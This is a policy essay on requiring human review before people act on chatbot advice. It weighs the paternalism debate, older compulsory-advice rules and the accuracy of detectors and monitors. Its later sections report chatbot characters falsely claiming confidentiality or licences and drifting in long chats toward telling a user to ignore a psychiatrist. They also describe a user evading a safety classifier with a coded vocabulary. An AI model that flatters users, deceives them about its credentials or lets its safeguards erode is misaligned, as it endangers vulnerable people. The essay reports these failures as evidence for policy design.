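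Mill considered a rule much like an approval requirement, under which people would always need a doctor's certificate to buy poison. He rejected it because it would make poisons sometimes impossible, and "always expensive", to obtain for legitimate uses. He did accept compulsory warning labels, because he thought a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the product is poisonous.

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan extends this position to modern medicine in *Three arguments against prescription requirements*. She compares two invented patients with diabetes. Debbie refuses the insulin her doctor recommends, and the law protects her choice. Danny wants insulin although his doctor recommends diet and exercise, and the law stops him from getting it. Flanigan thinks that whatever justifies respecting Debbie's choice also justifies respecting Danny's. Doctors know more about health, but patients know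 more about their lives as a whole. For example, a woman with cancer may reasonably refuse chemotherapy to preserve her fertility. Flanigan's strongest argument is that the choice belongs to the patient even if it is bad for her overall.

Christina Sandefur of the Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar point in *Tear Up the Permission Slip* (2017), part of a Cato Unbound online debate about Flanigan's views. No system can remove every risk, so she asks whether officials or patients should decide how much risk is acceptable.

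The patient on sertraline has an even stronger claim than Danny, because he wants to stop a drug. Prescription law restricts access to medicines, but it does not require a competent adult to keep taking them. Making him get a pharmacist's approval to stop would therefore give him less freedom than he has with his own doctor. Raising his dose would be closer to Danny's case.

The bioethicist Nir Eyal objects to Flanigan's argument in *Reconciling informed consent with prescription drug requirements*, saying that an absolute priority on avoiding coercion would also rule out seat belt laws and protections for research subjects. He is right that most people accept some paternalism, but fastening a seat belt takes a few seconds, while a consultation may take a week and require a fee. Another critic, Craig Klugman, argues in Cato Unbound's *Often, Doctor Knows Best* (2017) that some drugs harm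 people other than the person taking them. This is a good reason for control where it applies, and it could cover a saver whose children depend on his pension. But it is an argument for protecting other people rather than protecting users from themselves, and it would not justify a rule for every user.

In Cato Unbound's *Don't Let Medical Autonomy Become Abandonment* (2017), the bioethicist Alison Bateman-House worries that leaving a frightened patient alone with a list of side effects may be a poor way to respect him. Her point supports offering him a consultation with a pharmacist, but requiring one would need a further argument.

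A rule that binds the company instead of the user may still face the autonomy objection. Philosophers would call it paternalistic if its purpose were to protect users from risks they had knowingly accepted, even if the company profited from its advice. A ban on making cigarettes, for instance, restricts manufacturers but is meant to protect smokers. Mill does give some support for binding the company. He held that "Whatever it is permitted to do, it must be permitted to advise to do", but he was unsure whether this covered advisers who profit from their advice. His doubt applies more to a chatbot that earns commission on the funds it recommends than to one that gains nothing when a patient stops taking his tablets.

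Flanigan would let patients delegate treatment decisions to a doctor, and by the same reasoning an adult may delegate them to a chatbot. But someone who believes a chatbot's invented licence number is not making an informed choice, so even a soft paternalist, who would interfere only with choices that are uninformed or involuntary, could intervene.

### Consultation without a veto

A required consultation is much easier to defend than an approval rule because it leaves the final say with the user. It still interferes with him, since he must do something he would rather not do before he may act. A soft paternalist can accept it only if the conversation is used to find out whether he understands the risks and is choosing freely. The philosopher Joel Feinberg took roughly this view of legal interference in *Harm to Self*. As Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of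 Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought that preventing self-harm could justify a criminal prohibition only if the person's choice was less than substantially voluntary.

Roberts (2020), in *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate*, describes such a conversation in the most detail. He imagines a town where people can buy medicines without a prescription but must first talk to a pharmacist. Frank has read online that his headaches come from grinding his teeth, and he asks for Valium. The pharmacist tells him his diagnosis is probably wrong, suggests paracetamol and a visit to the doctor, and warns him about mixing Valium with alcohol. He then asks Frank to explain the risks, his reasons and what he hopes to achieve. Frank answers well and still wants Valium, so the pharmacist sells it to him.

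Roberts makes this conversation compulsory because information that is merely available may not reach the person who needs it. For example, a hiker who has never visited the bridge inspectors' website does not know that the bridge is unsafe. Flanigan also suggests making people consult a pharmacist or doctor before buying medicines, but she would let them opt out, perhaps if they gave up the right to sue. This would make the consultation more like a strong default than a requirement for the patient.

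A required consultation can also become a requirement to get approval. Roberts's pharmacist must refuse to sell to anyone who cannot show competence, and the standard rises with the risk of the decision. That is reasonable for a confused customer, but a reviewer who thinks a choice is foolish may conclude that the person does not understand it. The wife would be especially at risk of this if she had to convince a counsellor that she had good reasons for leaving. To respect her autonomy, the consultation would have to end after a fair warning, even if the reviewer disagreed with her.

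Roberts admits that he has no direct data on his proposal because, to his knowledge, nobody has tried it. He also concedes that pharmacists are under commercial pressure to work fast. If they rush the conversation, it takes up the patient's time with little benefit.

### People with no professional to ask

A right to decide after a consultation is of little use to someone who cannot get one. Mill saw the same problem with taxes meant to discourage drinking, writing that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" for people who cannot afford it. Hengesbach and Winters cite an estimate that the United States has about 1,600 people with anxiety or depression for every available provider.

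*New York's AI "professional advice" bill* argues that AI gives people the kind of information that others get from a well-placed contact. Its writer grew up on a low income and turned down advanced high school courses because of the test fees, without knowing that waivers existed. The piece also argues that AI helps people put symptoms in context while they wait weeks for an appointment. *Overcoming Paternalistic Barriers to Personalized Medicine in the AI Age*, from R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, makes the broader claim that people should have personalised medical, legal and financial advice that is effectively free.

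Much of this criticism targets bans. New York's Senate Bill 7263 would make companies liable for damage caused by chatbots that give the kind of "substantive" advice reserved for licensed professions, even if the companies used a disclaimer, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), objects that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and professional practice begins. Cautious companies might respond by having their chatbots refuse to answer.

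A rule that lets patients read the answer immediately but requires them to consult someone before acting would preserve most of the benefit these critics want to protect. Their objection is much stronger against requiring review before patients see the answer, because patients would then have to wait for it when pharmacists are scarce. Supporters can also propose free reviews, but these would not increase the number of pharmacists, and a patient in a rural area could still have to wait. A fair rule would have to let him go ahead without review when nobody is available within a reasonable time, so the people with the worst access to care would also have the least protection.

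Hengesbach and Winters accept that care is scarce but warn that rushing to fill the gap with chatbots may do more harm than good. Their warning is persuasive when someone could see a therapist instead, but much less so when a chatbot is the only help available.

### Fallible reviewers and better machines

Human advisers make mistakes, and some have an interest in the outcome. An adviser who earns a fee for managing a saver's money may be reluctant to recommend a cheap fund that needs no management. *New York Wants to Ban the AI That Outscores Doctors*, an advocacy piece from Garry's List, quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute calling the New York proposal "shortsighted at best and protectionist at worst". Licensed professionals would gain customers from a law that required people to consult them.

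Supporters of human review usually point to accountability. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) explains that licensed advisers owe clients a duty of care and carry professional indemnity insurance. It also reports that the UK's financial regulator found that more than a quarter of consumers trust AI for financial advice, although AI offers them no such protection. Insurance may compensate a client for bad advice, but it does not ensure that the advice is right. It also does not protect a wife whose reviewer is her sister, who has no licence and may have disliked the husband for years.

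A greater problem is that review could make outcomes worse if AI becomes better than the reviewer. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice in 3 of 100 cases. A reviewer corrects two of the three but talks users out of good advice in 3 of the other 97. Four users are then badly advised, one more than if nobody had checked. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, doctors with AI help already did worse than many models working alone.

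Those models received written cases, however, and a pharmacist can ask for facts a patient leaves out. This argument for human review will weaken as chatbots learn to ask better questions. Regulators could then test the chatbots instead of requiring human review. In Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, Bergman proposes a federal office, funded by developers' fees, that would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard.

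### Privacy and displacement

Some people ask a chatbot because they do not want to tell a person. Lockwood recognises that a chatbot can feel like an easy first step for someone who is embarrassed. A man who has hidden his gambling from his family may ask how to repay the debt, but stop if he learns that he must discuss it with an adviser. A wife could be in danger if her trusted contact talks to her husband.

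Supporters can answer that chatbots are less private than they seem. Lockwood warns that companies may store conversations, review them or use them to improve their systems, and that users do not get the confidentiality a psychologist or lawyer owes. All five chatbot characters that Hengesbach and Winters tested falsely claimed that conversations were confidential. A pharmacist bound by professional secrecy may well be safer to confide in. But better data protection would not remove the gambler's fear of seeing another person's reaction.

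Several of the young adults interviewed about their use of chatbots suggested a compromise in which users could choose to share a particular conversation with their therapist or export their chat history for a clinician. The researchers noticed that people reach decisions with AI that their clinicians never see, and sharing would help with this. But the idea was attractive because it depended on consent, which a compulsory version would remove. A rule could require users to talk to a reviewer without requiring them to share the transcript, but the reviewer would then have to rely on the user to report what the chatbot advised.

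People who find a rule intrusive may also go elsewhere. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on chatbots and vulnerable users, warns that overly restrictive replies lead people to disengage or find ways around them, while simply complying abandons a duty of care. The patient could say his question is research for a novel, move to one of the sites where characters falsely claim to have medical licences, or stop his tablets without asking anyone. No one has measured how many people would switch because of a review requirement. A rule may be worthwhile even if some users leave, but the most determined may leave first, and they may include those in the greatest danger.

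### Where the reviewer's expertise runs out

How much these objections matter depends on what the reviewer knows that the user does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects mistakes about how to reach one's goals, from strong paternalism, which overrides the goals themselves. A reviewer's training is useful mainly for weak paternalism.

The patient wants to stay well, and medicine has standards for reducing an antidepressant safely, so a pharmacist can tell him if his plan is too fast and explain why. The pharmacist has no special authority, however, on whether he would accept a higher risk of relapse to be free of side effects. The case for a compulsory conversation is strongest here, but it only justifies checking the plan and the patient's understanding of it, not making him keep taking the drug.

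Experts can judge only part of an investment decision. An adviser can correct a saver's mistake about charges or tax, or show him that he has put too much into one industry, but only the saver can decide how large a loss he could live with. In a consultation, the adviser could reasonably check the facts and then ask whether the saver has thought about the rest. If the saver understands that a fund is risky and wants it anyway, vetoing his choice would be hard paternalism.

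The wife's question depends mostly on what she values. She may put loyalty above happiness, or her own peace above keeping the family in one home, and no licence qualifies a reviewer to rank these for her. Professionals could help with only parts of the decision. A counsellor can point out that the chatbot has heard only one side, a lawyer can explain what would happen to the house, and a domestic violence worker may recognise danger that she has come to regard as normal. A reviewer who tried to answer the whole question would be replacing the chatbot's opinion about her marriage with another outsider's. If she is in danger, she needs a quick way to reach help, and having to consult someone before she leaves could keep her in the house another night.

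## What older compulsory-advice rules have achieved

Several countries already require people to consult someone, or to wait, before a personal decision takes effect. Researchers and auditors have studied four of these rules.

| Rule | Trigger | Who steps in | Can the person go ahead against advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription requirement | Buying a drug on the restricted list | A doctor or other prescriber | No |
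| UK pension transfer advice | Giving up guaranteed benefits worth more than £30,000 | A regulated financial adviser | Yes |
| US reverse mortgage counselling | Applying for a federally insured reverse mortgage | An independent counsellor | Yes |
| South Korean deliberation period | Filing for divorce by agreement | The family court, which may also recommend a counsellor | Yes, after one or three months |

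Only the prescription requirement gives the reviewer a veto. The pension and mortgage rules require a consultation, while the South Korean rule works mainly by making couples wait.

### Prescriptions

The American prescription requirement grew out of a 1938 law that required every drug to carry adequate instructions for safe use. The Food and Drug Administration then ruled that no label could make some drugs safe enough, and that people could buy those only with a doctor's prescription. The economist Peltzman argues in *By Prescription Only ... or Occasionally?* that this step had no factual basis. About a third of drug purchases already involved a prescription, and the rate of accidental poisoning deaths had fallen by about two thirds over the previous four decades.

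Peltzman compared 22 middle-income countries and territories in the 1970s. Nine, including Argentina and Spain, enforced their prescription rules, and thirteen, including Chile and Greece, did not. The nine had far fewer deaths from infectious disease, but they were also richer, and the difference disappeared once he adjusted for income and other factors. Both groups had similar rates of death from poisoning. Since poisoning usually declines as countries grow richer, Peltzman concluded that enforcement had raised poisoning deaths by 50% to 100%.

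His explanation is that people who treat themselves tend to avoid strong drugs. If they have to see a doctor, they get advice that makes such drugs safer, but they also become more willing to take them. He estimates that enforcement raised consumption of prescription-type drugs by more than half.

The poisoning result depends entirely on the adjustment for income, since the raw death rates were the same. The group of countries was also small, and they may have recorded causes of death differently. Peltzman calls the evidence crude and tentative. He counted only deaths, which leaves out any pain or disability that better prescribing prevented. Still, his study does not support the assumption that compulsory review saves lives.

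His explanation may matter more to a drafter than his estimate. A pharmacist's reassurance could lead the patient on sertraline to start a taper he would otherwise have put off. That might be good for him, but an evaluation that counted only the errors the pharmacist caught would not measure this effect.

Switching a single drug to over-the-counter sale, as the United States did with ibuprofen in 1984, allows a cleaner comparison because the country stays the same and only the rule changes. Peltzman expects easier access to make people choose milder drugs on the whole, though he accepts this may not hold for every drug switched. But a switch with no ill effects would still be weak evidence about antidepressants, because regulators tend to switch drugs that people can use safely without a doctor.

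### Advice before a pension transfer

Some British workplace pensions guarantee an income for life. Since April 2015, members with such "safeguarded" benefits worth more than £30,000 have had to take regulated advice before exchanging them for a pot of money to invest. They can still go ahead as "insistent clients" if the adviser recommends against the transfer. The saver would probably fall outside this rule, because his pension seems to be a pot already and he only wants to change the fund it is in.

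The rule was severely tested in 2017, when the financially troubled Tata Steel separated from the British Steel Pension Scheme. Members had a few months to make a complicated choice, and 7,834 of them transferred out. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022), about 95% of those who transferred had taken regulated advice. But when the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates advisers, reviewed 192 of the advisers' files, it found the advice unsuitable in 47% and suitable in 21%. The other files didn't contain enough information to judge.

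Most of the advisers earned a fee only if the client transferred. One steelworker, whom the auditors call John, gave up a pension worth £600,000 after two 20-minute meetings with an adviser who had offered him rugby tickets and a night away. By 2020 his new pension had lost £80,000.

The requirement may also have made others less watchful. The Pensions Regulator, a trade union and the scheme's administrators told the auditors that they had expected safeguards such as compulsory advice to protect members. In December 2017 the scheme's trustees wrote to about 12,000 members, urging caution and reminding them of the duty to take advice. The trustees warned about investment scams but not about bad advisers.

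Members might have done even worse without the rule. About a fifth of those who took advice did not transfer, and nobody knows how many of them would have transferred without seeing an adviser. Members whose claims went through the national compensation scheme had lost £82,600 on average, but this figure is hard to generalise because it covers only people whose advisers had gone out of business, and some other transfers did well.

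In October 2020 the FCA banned most fees that depended on a transfer going ahead. In *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020*, FCA economists Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson (2025) reported that firms advised 58,956 people in the year to March 2020, and 32,452 transferred. Four years later, firms advised 9,239 people and 3,981 transferred, while the number of specialist advisers had fallen from 3,614 to 1,646. Simon (2025), in *DB to DC transfers continue to fall*, reported a different FCA count, in which transfers fell again the following year, from 7,181 to 6,418.

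The ban was only one reason firms left the market. Rising yields on government bonds reduced the sums that schemes offered to departing members, and the median firm's insurance premium more than doubled between March 2019 and September 2022. Bridger and colleagues estimate in one model that the ban drove out 195 firms by September 2022, but they find no statistically significant effect in another. Pensions Age's *Advice market 'stable but evolving' as consolidation and technology reshape sector* reports that the total number of financial advisers has stayed at about 31,000 since 2021, so many specialists may have dropped this kind of work but remained advisers.

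Members now have more trouble getting advice. MoneyAge's *DB pension transfer market in a 'slump' amid adviser exodus* reports a warning from LCP, a pensions consultancy, that some people who could benefit from a transfer may lose out. Firms must also now charge the same whether they recommend transferring or staying. Before the ban, many people advised to stay paid nothing, because fees from those who transferred covered the work. By September 2022, people advised to transfer were paying about £7,100. The FCA also introduced a shorter form of advice, for which people advised to stay paid roughly £600 to £900, and sometimes nothing.

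Bridger and colleagues saw no evidence that firms were misusing the insistent-client route. They did not measure whether the advice had improved, partly because checking enough files would have burdened firms. FCA supervisors have found signs of improvement, but only in small samples. The regulator therefore knows that far fewer people transfer their pensions, but it has little evidence on whether the people who do are those for whom a transfer is suitable.

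### Counselling before a reverse mortgage

Advisers who were paid only when a transfer went ahead had a reason to recommend it. American reverse mortgages show what a consultation can do when the adviser has no such incentive. A reverse mortgage lets an older homeowner borrow against the house without making monthly repayments, though the owner must still pay property taxes and insurance. More than a million people have borrowed through the federally insured programme, according to the US housing department (HUD, 2022).

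Before signing an application or paying any fees, a borrower must meet an independent, HUD-approved counsellor who has passed an exam, according to NRMLA, the lenders' trade association. The counsellor cannot refuse the loan. Finance of America, a lender, says the borrower gets a certificate, usually valid for 180 days, and gives it to their lender if they decide to proceed.

Counselling did not prevent a serious default problem. *Reverse Mortgage Retrospective* (Lambie-Hanson and Moulton, 2020) reports that before later reforms, more than one in ten borrowers were in default because they had not paid their property taxes or insurance. The counselling also had weaknesses, and *Reverse Mortgages* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, called for better controls over it.

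HUD eventually sought measures beyond counselling. According to the record of a U.S. Senate hearing, it asked Congress for authority to assess borrowers' finances, set money aside for taxes and insurance where necessary, and limit how much borrowers could draw at the start. A counsellor can explain a tax bill, but a borrower who cannot afford it needs money set aside to pay it.

The default rate is a poor measure of what the counselling achieved, because it leaves out everyone who talked to a counsellor and decided not to borrow. There is also no uncounselled group of borrowers for comparison, since the rule covers them all. GAO's *Homeownership Counseling*, which looked at housing counselling more broadly, found that research suggested some benefits but that evaluation was difficult. *Reverse Mortgage Borrowing* found that financial well-being scores among borrowers who had completed the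 compulsory session ranged from 37 (low) at the 10th percentile to 76 (very high) at the 90th. Without a comparison group, these scores cannot show whether the session helped.

### Waiting to divorce

South Korea offers better evidence, because its courts introduced a wait at different times. Couples who agreed to divorce could once finish the process within hours. The Seoul Family Court imposed a one-week wait in March 2005, most other courts followed with their own, and a national rule began in June 2008. Under the *Korea Civil Code*, couples must now attend a guidance session at the family court and then wait three months if they have children to care for, or one month if not. The court may recommend professional counselling. Couples who still want to divorce can then do so, although parents must also settle custody and support.

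*Projection Bias in Divorce* (Lee, 2010), a preliminary study of 54 courts, found that divorces fell by about 4.7% after a court introduced a wait, while the number of couples filing did not change significantly. This suggests that the wait did not deter couples from filing, but that some changed their minds during it. Waits of less than three weeks had no measurable effect. The final version, *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee, 2013), reports the same pattern of fewer divorces and unchanged filings.

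The 2010 study also links the longer national wait to a drop of about 20% in divorces, but this estimate is probably too high. The data end in December 2008, about six months after the national rule began, and some couples probably divorced in 2009 instead.

*Between Calm and Passion* (Wie and Kim, 2015) found a lasting fall in divorces of about 9%. The wait did not affect couples who had already separated or who had conclusive grounds for divorce. This is encouraging for supporters of a delay, since it seems to have affected mainly people acting on a passing emotion. But couples who stay married may still be unhappy, and neither study shows that they were better off.

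Evidence on the long-term effects of divorce waiting periods is mixed. In 1974 Sweden introduced a six-month reconsideration period for couples with a child under 16 at home. Hertegård (2024), in *Divorce law reform, family stability, and children's long-term outcomes*, found that families with greater exposure to this rule were 18.8% less likely to divorce, and their children were 1.8% more likely to finish upper secondary school. This finding is a reason to make parents wait, but not couples without children. Wong (2021), in *Can't Wait Any Longer?*, found that remarriage became more common among older people in American states that shortened their waiting periods to a year and a half or less. Wong concludes that long waits may harm older women left poor by divorce, because remarriage can help them recover.

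Korean courts may shorten or waive the waiting period for an uncontested divorce if domestic violence would cause unbearable suffering, but the procedure is slow. According to the Daejeon Family Court's *Guide for an Uncontested Divorce*, the applicant must submit a statement, and if the court does not reply within seven days, the original date stands and the applicant cannot challenge it. The spouses must also normally come to court together to file. If the husband refuses, the wife has to sue for divorce on a ground such as extreme maltreatment.

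The option to sue for divorce may not protect victims of violence. After China introduced a 30-day cooling-off period for divorce in 2021, Sixth Tone's *Cool-Off Period Greatly Lowers Divorce Rate, China Says* reported that first-quarter divorces fell by about 70%, along with criticism that the policy put victims of violence at risk. Part of the fall occurred because many couples had rushed to divorce in December, before the rule took effect. Victims could still go to court, but *Decoupling* (2022), a book on China's divorce courts, describes judges who ignored women's claims of violence and focused on whether the couple might reconcile.

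### What carries over to chatbots

Each of these rules applies when a clerk sees a recognisable event, such as a request to transfer a pension worth £31,000. The clerk does not have to judge how wise the plan is or how determined the person seems. A clear line produces some arbitrary results, since someone with £29,000 does not have to take advice even if it is all they have. But a chatbot rule would have no application form to trigger it. A wife who types "Should I leave him?" may be complaining after a quarrel or about to leave.

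The British Steel case is a strong argument for paying reviewers the same whatever the person decides. This would rule out an adviser who earns a commission on the saver's new fund, or a pharmacist whose fee from a chatbot company depends on approving the patient's plan. Someone would still have to pay the reviewers. In the United States, HousingWire's *What you should know about reverse mortgage counseling* describes getting enough federal funding for counsellors as an ongoing problem.

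Finding enough reviewers would be harder still. Anthropic's sample included roughly 4,000 personal finance requests, nearly half the number of people British firms advised on pension transfers in the year to March 2024. Most of those requests probably concerned smaller matters than a pension, but the sample covered only a small part of one company's traffic. A drafter would need to know how many reviewers were available before deciding how many decisions to cover.

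An exemption for people in danger has to take effect quickly enough to protect them. In Korea, a request is in effect refused if the court does not answer within a week. A chatbot rule could instead exempt the wife as soon as she says she is afraid, without requiring proof. Some people would lie to avoid the wait, but that seems much less harmful than delaying someone in danger. The patient needs a similar exemption, because if he has a severe reaction to his tablets, he should get urgent medical help rather than wait for an appointment to discuss his dose.

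The comparison with chatbots is weakest on enforcement, because the older rules all rely on a gatekeeper. A pharmacy will not dispense the drug without a prescription, and a lender will not make the loan without a certificate. The rules do not cover earlier conversations. A steelworker could take bad advice from a colleague, and the law would apply only when he asked to move his pension.

Of the three users, only the saver has to go through a gatekeeper, and his provider could ask for proof of advice in the same way. Even the Korean waiting period delays only the legal end of a marriage, and a wife can move out during it. Its effect on divorces is therefore evidence of what a delay does when couples can't easily avoid it. A chatbot could tell the wife to wait a month, but she could close the app and leave that evening, so the same delay would probably change fewer decisions.

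The older rules also intervene later in the decision. Couples who file for divorce have usually made up their minds, at least for the moment, while many people who ask a chatbot are still working out what they want. A rule that held back the chatbot's answer until a reviewer had seen it would interrupt people while they were still thinking, which none of the older rules does.

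## Recognising a high-stakes decision in a conversation

A chatbot company would usually have to infer from ordinary conversation that someone is close to a decision, because there is no application form to trigger a review. The standard tool is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "needs review" and "does not need review". It can be a small model trained on labelled examples or a large one that follows written instructions.

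The deployer doesn't always have to infer the decision from the conversation. If the saver tells an agent to switch his fund, the agent has to submit a request to the provider's website, and the deployer can use that request to trigger human review. The patient and the wife can act without any such request, so the product has to recognise their decisions from the conversation alone.

### What a classifier reads

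A product could start by looking for people who want help with a decision. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) searched 1.77 million opening messages from public chatbot logs for requests for help with a decision about the user's own situation. They first selected messages that contained relevant keywords or were similar in meaning to sample requests, then used a small language model to classify them. This left 16,447 messages, or 0.93% of the total, including many about everyday choices such as which laptop to buy.

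In a sample of the messages that the first filter had rejected, 0.4% to 1.6% were requests for advice. The filter had rejected about 1.23 million messages, so it may have missed between 5,000 and 20,000 requests, possibly more than the whole process found.

Wanting advice is also different from being about to act. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users were handing decisions over, such as repeatedly asking "what should I do". Luettgau and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of the most important advice in each conversation. A detector for a review requirement would need both kinds of evidence. The strongest signs would probably be a date, an amount or a step already taken, as in "I halved it on Monday", "I've got the transfer form open" or "he's away on Thursday, so I'm going then".

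Accuracy figures for such judgments can overstate how well a model performs. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, a light screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating. A stronger model then came within one severity level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. But the scale had only four levels, so a model that always answered "mild" would have been within one level of every rating except "severe".

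It also matters which text a classifier examines. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health questions in chatbot logs, used a classifier that examined only the user's messages and required more than half of them to be about health. This is sensible for studying typical health conversations, but it would miss the patient if he spent an hour on his CV and then asked two questions about sertraline.

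A single message often doesn't show whether a decision is high-stakes. "OK, I'll do it" could refer to a divorce or a haircut. Emotional messages are especially hard to classify. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) used a classifier that labelled conversations as asking, doing or expressing. The classifier caught 78% of the expressive conversations, but only 35% of the conversations it labelled expressive were correctly labelled, because most people mixed personal disclosures with concrete requests. The wife might well do the same, describing a terrible evening and then asking what a solicitor costs. Better labels may be hard to get, since *DistressBench* (2026), a set of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, reports that turn-by-turn clinical safety labels were not reliable.

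### Harmful advice and high-stakes decisions

For the UK advice trial, Luettgau and colleagues trained a classifier to catch harmful advice before participants saw it. The classifier judged only the chatbot's replies. Licensed professionals had rated example replies from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful), and the classifier chose the correct level 70% of the time. It was 96% accurate when it only had to tell safe replies from harmful ones, but that test left out level 2, the borderline replies that are probably hardest to judge.

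The professionals often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, depending on the subject, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers dropped the least consistent raters and the most disputed replies, which made the labels more consistent but the test easier than real use.

Even a perfect version of this classifier could not enforce a review requirement, because it detects harmful advice rather than high-stakes decisions. It would miss a careful plan for coming off sertraline, which is harmless advice about a serious decision. It might also flag a bad tip about running shoes, even though the decision is trivial. In the trial, the stakes of the advice had practically no correlation with whether it was harmful (r = 0.03), though a weak correlation would have been hard to detect with so few harmful messages.

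The two kinds of detector also require different responses. When the trial's classifier flagged a reply, the software generated a new one, and nobody had to review it. The patient's decision would still need review even if the chatbot gave a good answer, because the answer may depend on facts he never mentioned, such as his earlier relapse.

### What existing detectors achieve

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a detector of high-stakes decisions. A probe is a very small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. Since the model is already running to answer the user, a probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a separate monitoring model of similar accuracy. When set to wrongly flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones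 and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The researchers conclude that neither is good enough to work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

Those figures come from fairly clear cases, because the researchers had removed examples with ambiguous stakes. Their high-stakes category is also broader than personal decisions and includes, for instance, requests for help harassing people. A single word could cause an error. The probe classified a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency". Humour sometimes made the probe overlook high stakes, so it might miss the wife's message if she joked about running away to Spain.

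Detectors of mental health crises have done better in tests. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, evaluated a filter made by Verily, the health technology company where most of them work. On 1,800 simulated messages, it caught 99% of crises and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the rest. But about 90% of the crisis messages stated the danger openly. On messages from another dataset, the filter still caught 98% of crises, but its false alarm rate rose to 14%.

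*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians found six that involved suicide or self-harm. An AI judge flagged all six, along with five that did not. It cleared more than 99% of the harmless conversations, but nearly half its flags were wrong.

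The safety classifier inside the chatbot Ash missed 80 confirmed cases in 20,000 conversations, although the chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of those cases. One user had explained a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in that code, the classifier did not react. Irrelevant details can also disrupt detection, as when normal laboratory results made ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappear.

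A company's choice of detector can change how many people it sends to review. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three AI judges on 3,000 items. The judges agreed on whether there was a crisis in about 93% of the items, but Claude flagged 16.2% and GPT-5 only 10.7%. If a law only told companies to detect serious cases, they could choose the less sensitive judge, which would also cost less because it would trigger fewer reviews.

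*Between the Lines* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the large asset manager BlackRock, tested whether language models could detect investment advice in simulated conversations. In some conversations, the advice became steadily more explicit. In others, it emerged only from the whole exchange, and no single message would have counted as advice. The models had much more trouble with the second type, even after seeing tailored examples. The saver's conversation could easily be of that type if he asks what an index fund is, mentions his age and then asks which funds have done well. But the paper tested only whether models could detect advice from the chatbot, so its method would not show whether the saver was about to follow it.

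None of these detectors targets the decision to leave a partner. Verily's filter covers abuse, so it might detect that the wife was in danger, but not that she was simply unhappy.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a product handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 6,000 need review. This rate is invented, but it is about a tenth of the share of Claude conversations in which people sought personal guidance. Suppose also the detector catches 90% of the 6,000 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

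The detector will find 5,400 of the 6,000 conversations that need review. It will also wrongly flag 2% of the 994,000 that don't, which is 19,880. The company therefore gets 25,280 flags, of which about 21% are right.

A second check by a slower, more careful model can improve this. Suppose it re-examines every flagged conversation, keeps 90% of the real cases and dismisses 90% of the false alarms. The last row of the table shows the result if it dismisses only half of the false alarms, perhaps because the same words mislead both models.

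| Arrangement | Real cases found | Real cases missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 5,400 | 600 | 19,880 | 21% |
| Second check dismisses 90% of false alarms | 4,860 | 1,140 | 1,988 | 71% |
| Second check dismisses 50% of false alarms | 4,860 | 1,140 | 9,940 | 33% |

If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, the first detector alone would create about 2,100 hours of work. A good second check would reduce this to about 570 hours, but the company would miss 540 more people whose decisions needed review. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes and language-model monitors seemed to make different kinds of errors, which gives some reason to expect a second check to be useful.

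However, the hypothetical detector is probably better than the monitors that McKenzie and colleagues tested on high-stakes conversations. The best of those monitors would find only 3,300 of the company's 6,000 cases and still raise 9,940 false alarms. How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. An unnecessary but brief suggestion to call a pharmacist does little damage, while an unnecessary compulsory wait does more.

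### Long conversations

A decision can also take shape so gradually that no moment stands out. Hengesbach and Winters recorded this in a January 2026 test of Character.AI for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. One researcher played the same invented user, an adult unhappy with the antidepressant Prozac, with five characters, in conversations of roughly 100 to 200 messages each.

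At message 48 of a conversation with one therapist character, the user first suggested stopping the drug. The character asked about side effects and whether the user had told the doctor. Fifteen messages later, it praised the user's bravery. Around message 97, it proposed cutting the dose by 20%, then cutting it again about a week later. When the user said that the psychiatrist thought the drug was helping, the character replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." A psychiatrist character stayed cautious for longer. It gave a firm warning at message 56, but offered to talk through a taper about 93 messages later.

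A detector that checked only the first mention of stopping would have found only a cautious reply. One that judged each message separately might have caught "how should I taper off the prozac?", but probably not "what do you think i should do". The second question names neither a drug nor a decision, yet the therapist character responded by recommending that the user trust their instincts over the doctor. A detector would have needed the earlier messages to recognise how serious the question was.

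The problem extends beyond Character.AI. Hengesbach and Winters quote OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. This is a good reason not to leave detection to the chatbot holding the conversation, because if its replies have drifted towards agreement, its judgment of whether to involve a human may have drifted too. A separate classifier could re-examine the whole conversation at intervals, under instructions that the user's earlier messages have not weakened.

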